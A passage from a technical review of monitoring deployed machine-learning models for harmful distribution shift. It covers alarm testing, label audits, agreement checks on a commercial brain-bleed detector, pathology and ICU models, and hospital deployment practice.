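| Martingale on confidence or inputs | no | new scores remain exchangeable with the earlier ones |
| Amoukou and colleagues, first version | no | the share of high errors stays within tolerance, if correct predictions are not flagged more often |
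| Podkopaev and Ramdas | yes | average error stays within tolerance |
| WATCH | yes | label probabilities stay the same and the weights are correct |

Suppose the hospital runs a martingale on confidence and sets the alarm at 100 units. If a new scanner lowers confidence on every scan but leaves the error rate at 10%, the alarm will almost certainly fire. The guarantee still holds because confidence has changed, but the alarm is false for a hospital concerned with accuracy.

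A pure concept shift does not change the confidences, so the alarm still has at most a 1% chance of ever firing, which is now its power to detect the harmful shift.

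## Testing an alarm and checking it against labelled samples

The hospital needs past data with both the model's outputs and the correct labels to find out how many harmful shifts an alarm will catch, and how soon. A guarantee on false alarms does not cover either question. Once the alarm is running, the hospital can measure the model's accuracy directly on small labelled samples.

### Replaying past shifts

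A test of one or more candidate alarms can go as follows:

1. State the loss that matters as a number, such as accuracy below 80% or five extra missed cancers per 1,000 scans. Dolin and colleagues leave this tolerance to clinical judgement.
2. Gather labelled data from sites, devices and periods that played no part in training the model or setting the alarm. Divide them into batches of the size the alarm will see in use.
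3. Include shifts that change the inputs without raising the error rate.
4. Set the threshold of every candidate so that all have the same false alarm rate over the same period, and only then compare their power and delay.
5. For each shift, plot the signal against the true error rate.

The hospital should hold out whole sites or devices, because a random split would put images from the same scanner on both sides. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues used 88 brain scans from one scanner for training and calibration and tested on 565 scans from 12 others. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* splits by time instead, using an early period for training, the next for labelled reference data, and later days, weeks or months as test batches.

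Sites where the model stayed accurate even though the images looked different are a good source of harmless shifts. Without such shifts, the test cannot show whether an alarm responds to errors or to any change.

The false alarm rate has to be considered before power because any alarm can gain power by firing more often. Suppose alarm A catches 90% of harmful batches and fires in 30% of normal weeks, while alarm B catches 70% and fires in 5%. If A's threshold is raised until it also fires in 5% of normal weeks, A may catch fewer harmful batches than B.

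Measuring a low false alarm rate takes a lot of normal data. In 100 normal weeks, an alarm with a 5% weekly false alarm rate would typically fire between three and seven times. The hospital could draw thousands of random batches from one pool of source scans, but these would lack the ordinary variation between real weeks, so the measured rate would probably be too low.

### A high correlation with one large miss

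Suppose the hospital tests mean confidence on ten shifts. Nine are artificial corruptions that reduce accuracy by 0 to 40 points in steps of 5, and confidence falls by 0.6 points for each point of accuracy lost. The tenth is a new patient group, on which accuracy falls by 20 points but confidence falls by only 2. Across all ten shifts, the correlation between the fall in accuracy and the fall in confidence is 0.93. An alarm set to fire when confidence falls by 6 points would still miss the tenth shift. On a plot, that shift would lie far from the line formed by the others.

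The 6-point threshold matches a 10-point loss of accuracy on the nine corruptions but not on the new patients. Su and colleagues' results on new subtypes pointed to the same problem. Corruptions are useful for checking that an alarm works at all, but the threshold should also be tested on real changes of site, device or period.

### Several signals on the same shifts

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues compared four scores on the same shifts. The table gives the mean absolute error of accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for each score combined with average thresholded confidence (ATC). The Doctor score uses the sum of the squared class probabilities.

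| Data | Shifts | Confidence | Entropy | Doctor | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 95 corruptions | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 95 corruptions | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Skin lesions | 7 other institutions | 8.3 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 4.9 |

With ATC, energy was the worst score on CIFAR-10 and the best on the other two datasets. Someone who used corrupted CIFAR-10 images to choose a score would have rejected the one that worked best on real skin images, though seven institutions are too few to settle the ranking. The ranking also depends on the estimator. With temperature scaling, energy had the largest error on all three datasets. On skin lesions, its error was 20.1 points, compared with 8.9 to 11.0 for the other scores. A hospital therefore has to test the score and the estimator together.

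*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares estimators on radar detection with two and five classes. Confidence-based methods tended to underestimate the error rate under shift. Estimators based on optimal transport, which finds the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another, tracked the error rate more closely. These estimators compare the detector's outputs with the distribution of labels in the training data, so a real change in how common each class is could probably make their estimates less accurate.

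### How many labels an audit needs

A labelled audit can settle whether accuracy has fallen, whatever kind of shift has occurred. If accuracy was $p_0$ and is now $p_1$, the approximate number of randomly chosen labels needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 give a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. Starting from 90%, the numbers are:

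| Accuracy now | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 33 |
| 80% | 69 |
| 85% | 253 |
| 87% | 670 |

A radiologist could detect the scanner change by rereading a few dozen scans, but detecting a three-point fall in performance would take 20 times as many. The formula slightly overstates power for small samples. The exact power is 75% with 33 labels and an alarm triggered at seven errors, and 82% with 40 labels and an alarm triggered at eight.

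These numbers are for detecting any fall from an accuracy of 90%, which is treated as known. Showing that accuracy has fallen below a tolerated minimum of 80% takes more labels, about 420 if the true accuracy is 75%. Each test is also valid for only one audit, so a hospital that checks after every new label needs a confidence sequence instead.

### Random audits and audits of flagged cases

Staff may prefer to audit the scans that an OOD score has flagged, since errors are more common among them. After the scanner change in the earlier example, the classifier misread 80 of the 200 flagged scans and 170 of the other 800.

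But auditing only the flagged scans would give an accuracy of 60%, when the true figure is 75%. Comparing audits of flagged scans over time can mislead even more. Suppose in a normal week the score flags 50 scans and the classifier misreads 30 of them. Accuracy on flagged scans would then rise from 40% to 60% after the scanner change, even though overall accuracy fell from 90% to 75%.

The hospital can correct this by auditing some scans from each group and weighting the results by group size. With error rates of 40% on flagged scans and 21.25% on the rest, the overall error rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 21.25% = 25%. More generally, the hospital can weight each audited scan by one divided by its probability of selection. If the hospital never audits unflagged scans, no weighting can recover the overall error rate.

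Weighting removes the bias but does not necessarily make the estimate more precise. With 50 labels from each group, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 4.8 points, compared with 4.3 for 100 random labels. The hospital could instead run a random audit to measure accuracy and a separate review of flagged scans to find and correct errors.

### Combining labels with a second model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use unlabelled inputs to make a small random audit more precise. A second model supplies provisional labels for all inputs, and the true labels correct its mistakes. For classification error, the estimate is

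$$\widehat{\mathrm{error}} = \eta\,\hat D_{\text{unlabelled}} + \bigl(\widehat{\mathrm{error}}_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,\hat D_{\text{labelled}}\bigr)$$

Here $\hat D$ is the disagreement rate between the deployed model and the second model, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the provisional labels. Suppose the two models disagree on 18% of this week's unlabelled scans. On 100 labelled scans, they disagree on 19 and the deployed model is wrong on 26. With $\eta = 1$, the estimated error is 18% + (26% − 19%) = 25%.

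The estimate is right on average, even with a bad second model, if the labelled and unlabelled scans come from the same distribution and $\eta$ is chosen from earlier data. A good second model reduces the estimate's random variation. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the ordinary audit. Zhang and colleagues combine the estimate with Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential limits, so the alarm keeps its guarantee under any kind of shift.

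In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The average error since the start crossed the tolerated limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 800, while a monitor without labels never raised one. The combined method's lead of about 40 steps is a modest gain. The test allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit on false alarms would lengthen the delays.

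### Asking for labels when the estimate becomes uncertain

Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, estimate accuracy under gradual shift and request labels only when the estimate becomes uncertain. The method works as follows:

1. Use optimal transport to match each new batch to the previous one, so that similar inputs are linked.
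2. Follow the links back through all the batches to the labelled source data. Each new input inherits a mixture of source labels.
3. Compare these inherited labels with the model's predictions to estimate accuracy.
4. For each input, compute the standard deviation of its estimated loss. If the average over the batch exceeds 0.1, request true labels for the inputs with the highest values and use them to replace the inherited ones.

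Suppose the classifier predicts cancer for a scan whose links lead back to source scans of which 80% show cancer. Its estimated chance of being right is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If a quarter of the scans are like this, and the links agree for each of the others, giving a standard deviation of 0, then the average standard deviation is 0.1, which is at the threshold. This average is used to trigger a request for labels and is not a margin of error for the accuracy estimate.

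Koebler and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} L_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ limits how far the inputs move at step $i$ and $L_i$ limits how fast the labels can change with distance. The limit grows with every step, so the method eventually needs new labels.

When data shifts gradually, matching each batch to the one before it can give better accuracy estimates than matching it directly to the source data. In one test, two crescent-shaped classes rotated by 2 degrees per step for 100 steps. For a small neural network, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 37 points on average. Matching each batch directly to the source data gave an error of 23 points, and matching batches in sequence gave 10. Requesting labels reduced the error to about 2 points.

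In the same test, the method requested labels 10 times when it chose which inputs to label and 23 times when it labelled inputs at random, with about equally accurate estimates. But each request covered half the batch, which would mean 500 scans at the hospital. A random audit of 500 scans would measure accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, so the saving comes from the steps where the method requests no labels.

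The advantage over ATC was much smaller on distorted photographs from ten ImageNet classes, where the average error without new labels was 5.4 points, compared with 6.6 for ATC. Koebler and colleagues also tested real change over time. They trained a network to classify the gender of students in yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934 and tracked its accuracy on portraits up to 2013. Accuracy dropped sharply after 1966 and later partly recovered. Only their method's estimates followed the drop, but it needed new labels to follow the recovery.

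The method does not suit sudden shifts. Its trigger can also fail when all the links lead to the same wrong label, because the uncertainty is then low. A pure concept shift would not trigger a request either, because it leaves the links unchanged.

### Decisions made before the labels arrive

Solozobov proposed a framework in April 2026 for judging whether the evidence about a model is still good enough to act on while labels are missing. It combines four measures, each between 0 and 1:

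$$S = A\,(0.2\,C + 0.3\,F + 0.3\,R + 0.2\,P)$$

- $C$, completeness, is the share of decisions whose labels have arrived.
- $F$, freshness, falls with the age of the latest labels, to 0.55 after 30 days.
- $R$, reliability, is the model's F1 score when labels are available.
- $P$, representativeness, measures how closely current inputs resemble the source data.

The gate $A$ is 1 unless completeness or reliability falls below its minimum, in which case it reduces the whole score. Solozobov treats a score of at least 0.8 as sufficient and one below 0.5 as insufficient. The weights are for fraud detection, and each organization must decide what action a low score requires.

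When labels are unavailable, the framework estimates reliability and representativeness from up to seven kinds of signal. These are the model's output scores, input features, uncertainty, disagreement with other models, operational signs such as complaints, projections from early labels, and approximate labels from other sources. Solozobov tested the first three kinds on 590,540 online transactions, using the first 30 days as source data and simulating changes in five later windows. The table shows the results for the last window.

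| Simulated change | F1 | Score with labels | Score without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.167 | 0.294 |
| Inputs | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.105 |
| Inputs and labels | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.159 |
| Labels only | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.294 |

The score fell far below 0.5 even without a simulated change, because the labels were old and incomplete. The framework is designed to measure the quality of the evidence as well as the model, so a low score is not a sign that accuracy has fallen.

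Solozobov reports detection in all five windows when the inputs changed and in none when only the labels did. A change counted as detected if the score was more than 0.05 below its value in the same window without the simulated change. Nobody can make that comparison in real use. In the first window, the changed inputs left F1 almost the same, at 0.179 compared with 0.178, so that detection would be a false alarm if the alarm were meant to detect harm.

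### What to do when the alarm fires

The data pipeline is the first thing to check, because a fault there can look like a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives an example from a music streaming service that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded listening falls when customers listen less, in which case more of them are about to leave. It also falls when a failed table join replaces their activity with zeros, even though their behaviour has not changed.

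An accuracy estimate that assumes the wrong cause can be worse than no estimate. The table gives the mean absolute error of estimated F1 under three assumptions.

| What happened | Assume nothing changed | Assume customers changed | Assume recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of them | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

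Engineers may find the cause in logs of failed joins, software versions and update times. They can then reproduce the fault on labelled reference data, weighted to resemble current customers, and compare F1 with and without the fault. The difference estimates how much a repair would improve F1 and helps engineers decide what to repair first, because a fault that affects many columns may lower F1 much less than a short delay in one important input.

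If the pipeline is working properly, or the cause is still unclear, the hospital can use a random audit to establish whether accuracy has fallen. It should sample each scanner separately, because a loss on one may not show in the average. Dolin and colleagues likewise recommend identifying the affected patients and collecting labels for them, though they consider finding such groups an open problem.

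The hospital may need to restrict use before the audit is complete. It could have a radiologist read every scan from the new scanner and keep using the classifier for the old scanners. Waiting for labels would lead to 150 extra wrong readings a week, whereas a false alarm would only take up some of the radiologists' time.

If the model's predictions are still acceptable and staff need correct probabilities, recalibrating it with labels from the new scanner is enough. Temperature scaling does not change the predicted class, so it cannot restore lost accuracy. For a two-class model, moving the decision threshold may help if the scores still separate the classes well. Otherwise the hospital has to retrain the model or stop using it on those scans.

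Retraining before repairing a pipeline fault would fit the model to the faulty data, so the model could fail again after the repair. The hospital should also keep some of the new labels out of training to test the new model, then measure the alarm's normal level again and reset its thresholds, because the old values were set for the old model.

### What a silent alarm does not show

Suppose a harmful shift occurs in one quarter out of ten, and the alarm has a power of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% per quarter. If the alarm doesn't go off in a given quarter, the probability that a harmful shift has occurred falls to about 2%. But the 80% applies only to shifts like those in the test. For a pure concept shift, the power is 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, so the absence of an alarm leaves the probability at 10%.

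An alarm on overall accuracy can also miss serious harm to a small group. If 50 of 1,000 weekly scans come from one group of patients and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only 2 points. Separate alarms for each group could catch this, but each would be based on fewer scans and would need a stricter threshold to keep the total number of false alarms from rising.

An alarm may be silent because it has stopped receiving data, so Solozobov's framework reports monitoring failures separately from declines in the evidence.

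Random audits should continue while the alarm is silent, and Solozobov recommends checking labels at intervals shorter than the longest gap the organization can tolerate. A small audit that raises no warning gives little reassurance. If a radiologist finds three errors in 33 scans, the observed error rate is 9%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about 22%.

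## Alarms for medical imaging and clinical prediction models

A hospital that buys an AI product often sees only its answers. Without the network, training data or probabilities, the hospital can't compute confidence, entropy or distances between features. It can still run its own models on the same scans and count how often their answers differ from the product's.

### Five networks that check a brain-bleed detector

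Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built such a check at Stanford. They monitored a commercial detector, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that classifies head CT studies as "bleed" or "no bleed". They trained five networks with different architectures for the same task on 18,370 studies from a public competition, then compared the networks' outputs with the detector's on 2,919 stored studies from Stanford. The results below are from the May 2025 preprint; npj Digital Medicine published the study that October.

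| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the detector | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one network disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |
| All studies | 2,327 | 592 | 20% |

The detector was about four times as likely to be wrong when at least one network disagreed with it. But in 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%, all five networks gave the same wrong answer. Most of these 138 CT scans showed either a very subtle bleed or something that looks like blood on CT, such as a calcification or a tumour.

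Missed bleeds are the main concern. The detector missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds and wrongly reported a bleed in 60 of the 1,604 other studies. The unanimous errors included 117 missed bleeds, and Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement in such cases could give a radiologist false confidence.

### Why rare bleeds make the check less useful

Fang and colleagues used the level of agreement to decide which studies a radiologist should review more closely. If the detector detects a bleed, the check flags the study when at most two of the five networks agree. If it detects no bleed, the check flags the study only when all five disagree. A false alarm is a flagged study that the detector classified correctly.

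They resampled the studies to simulate hospitals where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed. At Stanford, the actual share was 35% for inpatients, 9% for outpatients and 7% in the emergency department. They also assumed radiologists would correct every error among the flagged studies, so the gains are a best case.

The paper reports the gain as a relative increase in accuracy among the detector's "bleed" or "no bleed" answers. The false alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The last two columns of the table give both as approximate counts, calculated from the published figures.

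| Scans with a bleed | Detector's answer | Relative gain in accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | bleed | 4.7% | 8 | 9 |
| 15% | bleed | 11% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 5% | bleed | 38% | 11 | 1.4 |
| 30% | no bleed | 3.4% | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | no bleed | 1.4% | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | no bleed | 0.41% | 4 | 14 |

When bleeds are rare, the detector misses fewer of them, so reviewing its "no bleed" answers corrects fewer errors. There are also more scans without a bleed, which are the source of false alarms. Fang and colleagues conclude that, for "no bleed" answers, the false alarms outweigh the benefit of review at bleed prevalences of 15% and 5%.

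That conclusion depends on how one weighs an unnecessary review against a missed bleed. At 5%, radiologists would review about 18 "no bleed" scans to find four missed bleeds, which many hospitals would probably accept. A bigger problem is that the detector misses about 20 bleeds per 1,000 scans at that rate, so about 16 would remain undetected.

The check works better on "bleed" answers when bleeds are rare, because more than half of those answers are then wrong. At 30% prevalence, it raises about one false alarm for every error it corrects, although the paper's percentages make the trade-off look clearly favourable.

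The check improved as networks were added, up to a total of four or five, and the benefit of more training data levelled off at around 10,000 studies. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, so a hospital needs to test such a check separately on each group.

### Tracking agreement over time

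Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement by day, week or month to detect a decline in the detector's performance. They did not test this, and their counts suggest that it would miss a decline caused by a rise in the share of studies with a bleed. The detector was wrong on 40% of studies with a bleed and only 4% of those without one, but the networks all agreed with it at similar rates in the two groups, 57% and 54%.

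Suppose the share of patients with a bleed rises from 5% to 30%, while scans with a bleed and scans without one look the same as before. The detector's error rate would rise from about 6% to 15%, but the share of scans with full agreement would rise only from 54% to 55%. An alarm based on full agreement would almost certainly miss this label shift. The shift would show in the share of scans that get a "bleed" answer, which would rise from about 7% to 20%.

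A hospital may not need a label-free signal for long-term tracking, because radiologists normally read these scans themselves and their reports contain a diagnosis soon afterwards. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues assessed ChatGPT-4 Turbo as an automated monitor for a commercial bleed detector. Their retrospective study covered 332,809 head CT examinations from 37 US radiology practices. About 4% of the examinations had a positive flag, so the 5% rows in the table may be closest to routine use at many practices.

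The five networks can warn a radiologist while the scan is still on the screen. Labels taken from reports arrive too late to help that patient, but they can show whether the detector's error rate is rising.

### Agreement between tumour outlines

Developers of segmentation models often have several networks already. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the training data into five parts and train five models, each on a different four of the parts. The final outline comes from the average of their predictions. Gottlich, Korfiatis and colleagues (2023), in *AI in the Loop*, used disagreement between such models to find poor outlines of kidney tumours:

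1. Each of the five models outlines the tumour.
2. For each of the ten pairs of models, compute the Dice score, which measures overlap. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't touch.
3. Flag the image if the median of the ten scores is lower than the typical agreement between human experts. Gottlich and colleagues took limits of 0.90 for CT and 0.825 for MR images from earlier studies.

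The models were trained on images from the researchers' own institution, and the CT model was also tested on KiTS21, a public collection. The Dice scores in the table measure how closely the final outline matches one drawn or corrected by people.

| Images | Flagged | Mean Dice, all images | Mean Dice, flagged | Mean Dice, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, own institution | 8 of 50 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
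| MR, own institution | 8 of 50 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| CT, KiTS21 | 122 of 300 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

The KiTS21 tumours had a median volume of 67 ml, compared with 213 ml in the institution's own CT data. The KiTS21 scans also came from a single contrast phase, whereas the training data mixed several. The flags worked for the whole batch, since the share of flagged images rose from 16% to 41% as the mean Dice score fell. They also worked for single images, since the outlines without a flag were nearly as good as those on familiar images.

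A hospital can make the rule stricter by using the lowest of the ten scores instead of the median. On KiTS21, this flagged 162 images and raised the mean Dice score of the rest to 0.91. Using the highest score flagged only 74 images, and the rest averaged 0.85.

The limits are less reliable than the results suggest. The MR limit came from a study of 17 patients with Wilms tumour, a different kidney cancer. Gottlich and colleagues recommend that users measure expert agreement on their own task. Any two of the five models share three quarters of their training images, so they can learn the same mistake and agree on a poor outline. MOVAL, by contrast, needs only one model to estimate overlap.

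### Errors on tissue slides from another country

Pathology laboratories prepare tissue differently and use different scanners to digitize the slides. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that the choice of scanner affects even large pretrained models and weakens the tools built on them.

Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, tested whether uncertainty estimates still identify errors at a new centre. They trained networks to find breast cancer in small patches of lymph node images from the Netherlands and tested them on patches from Sweden. The Swedish data contained ductal cancer, the most common type, and lobular cancer, which is often harder for pathologists to see.

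The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. The ensemble score uses the average prediction of five networks.

| Test images | Accuracy | One network's confidence | Ensemble's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 91.4% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Sweden, all | 91.8% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sweden, ductal | 93.9% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Sweden, lobular | 82.3% | 0.66 | 0.68 |

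The change of country did little harm to accuracy or error detection. Lobular cancer reduced both, so the warning was weakest on the images with the most errors. Every method's AUROC for error detection was below 0.60 at the decision threshold that gave the highest accuracy on lobular images. Su and colleagues found a similar decline in how well scores ranked errors above correct predictions when ordinary photographs showed new subtypes.

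The ensemble's AUROC was only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than a single network's. Monte Carlo dropout was much worse than either, at 0.63 on the Dutch images and 0.62 on the Swedish ones.

Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also conclude that the ensemble's entropy performs less well at the new centre than a score based on its average prediction, but this is doubtful. With two classes, both scores rank the images in the same order, so their AUROCs must be equal. The paper reports equal AUROCs on the Dutch images but 0.77 and 0.79 on the Swedish ones, which suggests a problem in the calculation.

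Newer work is more favourable to ensembles. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) evaluates models on a different collection of lymph node slides from the one they were trained on. Ensemble uncertainty still identified likely errors on whole slides, but a single model's uncertainty was not always sufficient.

### When a batch warning works but flags do not

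An experiment with a deliberately biased training set in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* shows how an uncertainty score can fail on individual slides and still give a useful warning about a batch. The score measured how much predictions varied under dropout, and its threshold rejected the most uncertain 10% of internal slides.

The same threshold rejected 50% of slides from outside. Accuracy on the remaining half was between 63% and 69%, no better than on all the outside slides together, so the flags would not have helped a laboratory decide which predictions to trust. But a rise in rejections from 10% to 50% would have been a good reason to stop using the model on those slides altogether.

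A model's confidence alone can also detect unfamiliar slides well. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* describes TRUECAM, a system that divides each slide into tiles and averages the model's confidence over them. Low average confidence separated unfamiliar slides from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for a score based on the model's separate uncertainty estimate. This result doesn't show whether low confidence also detects the model's errors.

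### Prediction sets for prostate biopsies

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) added prediction sets to an AI system that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. Each set can contain "benign", "cancer" or both, and a slide goes to a pathologist if its set contains both. They chose a target coverage of 99.9%.

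| Slides | AI alone wrong | Correct class missing from the set | Both classes in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory and scanners as the training data (794) | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| Rare tissue types (179) | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

The share of sets containing both classes rose with the AI's error rate, so it would have worked as a warning that needs no labels. But it would have meant a lot of extra review, since the AI alone had correctly classified about 100 of the 143 rare slides that went to a pathologist.

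Olsson and colleagues trained the system on images from one type of scanner and tested it on 449 slides, each digitized on both that type and another. The prediction sets met their error targets on images from the familiar scanner, but on images from the new one they missed the correct class more often than allowed at every target. Because the slides were identical, differences in patients or tissue preparation cannot explain the loss of coverage.

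Coverage also failed on slides from two other hospitals. A statistical test detected the change with 49 slides from the new scanner and with 10 and 12 slides from the two hospitals. It is encouraging that so few slides were enough, but the paper does not make clear whether the test can run without the true diagnoses. Differences between patients may also have made the change easier to detect at the two hospitals. Benign slides made up 56% of the calibration data, compared with 33% at one hospital and 71% at the other.

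### Unfamiliar patients in intensive care

Hospital records present a different problem, because a new kind of patient may have values that are each ordinary but unusual in combination. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested whether uncertainty scores can detect such patients. Its models use the first 48 hours of intensive-care data to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The data included 21,139 stays from a hospital in Boston and 38,072 from a collection covering many US hospitals.

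The models included single networks, ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and other Bayesian approximations. Ulmer and colleagues also tried two simple models of the inputs themselves, which learn what ordinary records look like without predicting death. They ran three kinds of test:

- **Corrupted values.** They multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most of the mortality models became more confident as the values became more extreme, so their scores did much worse than guessing at detecting the corruption. The two models of the inputs detected it better.
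- **Missing patient groups.** They left one group out of training, for example patients with epilepsy, patients of one ethnicity or those admitted for planned treatment. Newborns were the only group that the scores could reliably separate from other patients, and their features differed most from the rest. Even the models of the inputs failed on the other groups.
- **Another data source.** They trained on one collection and tested on the other. The two models of the inputs again did best. The collections hardly overlapped when plotted together, so an alarm should have found this change easy to detect.

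Rising confidence on corrupted values is consistent with Hein and colleagues' theorem about scaled-up inputs. A hospital can catch many of these values by checking that each measurement is within a plausible range before the model uses it.

The failures on patient groups are harder to interpret, because a mortality model may predict equally well for groups absent from its training data. D3M's tests on hospital records address this problem more directly by comparing its alarms with changes in the model's performance.

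### Stable rankings with incorrect risks

A clinical prediction model can also fail in a way that accuracy and AUROC don't detect. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates. In another of their examples, a model trained where 10% of patients develop sepsis and used where 20% do may underestimate everyone's risk. Doctors who treat patients above a fixed risk would then treat too few.

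Label-free scores may miss this because the model's outputs can look normal. But for outcomes such as death in hospital, the labels usually arrive within weeks, and a simple count can reveal the error. If the predicted risks of 1,000 patients add up to 100 deaths and 150 patients die, the model is clearly underestimating the risk, because chance would typically change the count by only about 10 deaths.

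How often a hospital needs to check depends on the pace of change. In another study that Guan and colleagues describe, models that predicted hospital deaths in Maryland stayed effective for more than a year after training but gradually declined.

### Monitoring in daily hospital use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from stored data, which can show how many errors a score catches but not whether busy staff respond to the warnings or whether patients benefit. According to Fang and colleagues' policy brief, most AI systems deployed in radiology still lack robust monitoring.

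*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring in routine use. Six hospitals have installed PACS-AI, which runs models on images from the hospital's archive and shows the results to clinicians. The Montreal Heart Institute runs three models automatically on its coronary angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. The Ottawa Heart Institute also uses the platform on new patients, while the other four sites mainly analyse old images.

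The platform's quality signal comes from clinicians, who can rate any result. If approval falls below a set level, the model is due to be re-examined. Over 13 weeks in Montreal, clinicians gave 638 ratings, 78% of them positive.

This approval rate is a poor estimate of accuracy. The ratings covered only 15% of the reports, and clinicians review flagged or conflicting cases more often than others. Of the 140 negative ratings, 38 were complaints about unclear text or slow results. Rating a random sample of cases would remove the selection problem, though a clinician's opinion may still be wrong.

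PACS-AI also records every input and output, so it could support the label-free alarms described earlier. Kadoury and colleagues say the recording allows continuous monitoring of input drift, but they give no results for such an alarm.

Experience in Montreal suggests that simpler checks deserve attention too. Over about six weeks, 92 of 607 jobs failed because the imaging study lacked the images the model needed. The platform rejected these jobs before the model ran, so clinicians received an explicit failure instead of a misleading prediction.

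The developers also found that different versions of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. They now send ten benchmark examinations with each model, and each hospital confirms before use that the model reproduces the expected predictions. A hospital could repeat this check after every software update. Because the ten examinations stay the same, a change in the predictions cannot be due to a change in patients or scanners.

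### An alarm that fires without a shift

Even an alarm that uses labels can be unreliable if its threshold doesn't account for chance variation. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a prototype in which language-model agents compare a model's results on new labelled images with its original test results. If any measure, such as recall for one class, falls by more than 5%, the system retrains the model.

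The workflow retrained eight of 18 models. Six of the eight were tested on random splits of the original data, where no shift was expected. Tzanis and Klontzas acknowledge that these experiments mainly show that the workflow runs and responds to sampling variation. In a hospital, most of those six warnings would probably be false alarms.

The prototype checks several measures for each class against one fixed limit, which makes false alarms by chance more likely. It also treats images from the same patient as independent, although they provide less evidence than the same number of images from different patients. Setting the threshold according to the number of patients and correcting for the number of measures would reduce both problems.

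### What regulators ask for

Tzanis and Klontzas write that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires surveillance of high-risk AI systems after they reach the market. For the United States, they point to FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a company repeatedly improve a medical algorithm within limits set in advance. Kadoury and colleagues note that the guidance calls for update criteria to be specified in advance, so a company that wants to retrain a model after an alarm has to plan for this beforehand.

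In a May 2026 policy brief, Fang and colleagues wrote that regulators had moved toward overseeing medical devices throughout their use. However, they found few guidelines on how to monitor and report a model's confidence in real time. They propose that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. They also suggest that the American College of Radiology include real-time monitoring in the accreditation process it is developing for AI tools.

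Fang and colleagues say an independent body may need to oversee the monitoring because vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work. Requiring vendors to disclose only the probability behind each answer would let hospitals track confidence and entropy without training five networks of their own.

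## Alarms for deployed language models

A classifier produces one probability distribution for each input, while a language model produces one for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. An answer of 300 tokens has 300 distributions, and anyone building an alarm has to decide how to combine them.

Some of these distributions reflect a choice of wording rather than doubt about the facts. Suppose the hospital also runs an assistant that answers patients' questions, and a patient asks what time the clinic opens. The answer might begin with "The", "It" or "We", so the first token has high entropy even if every version gives the same correct time.

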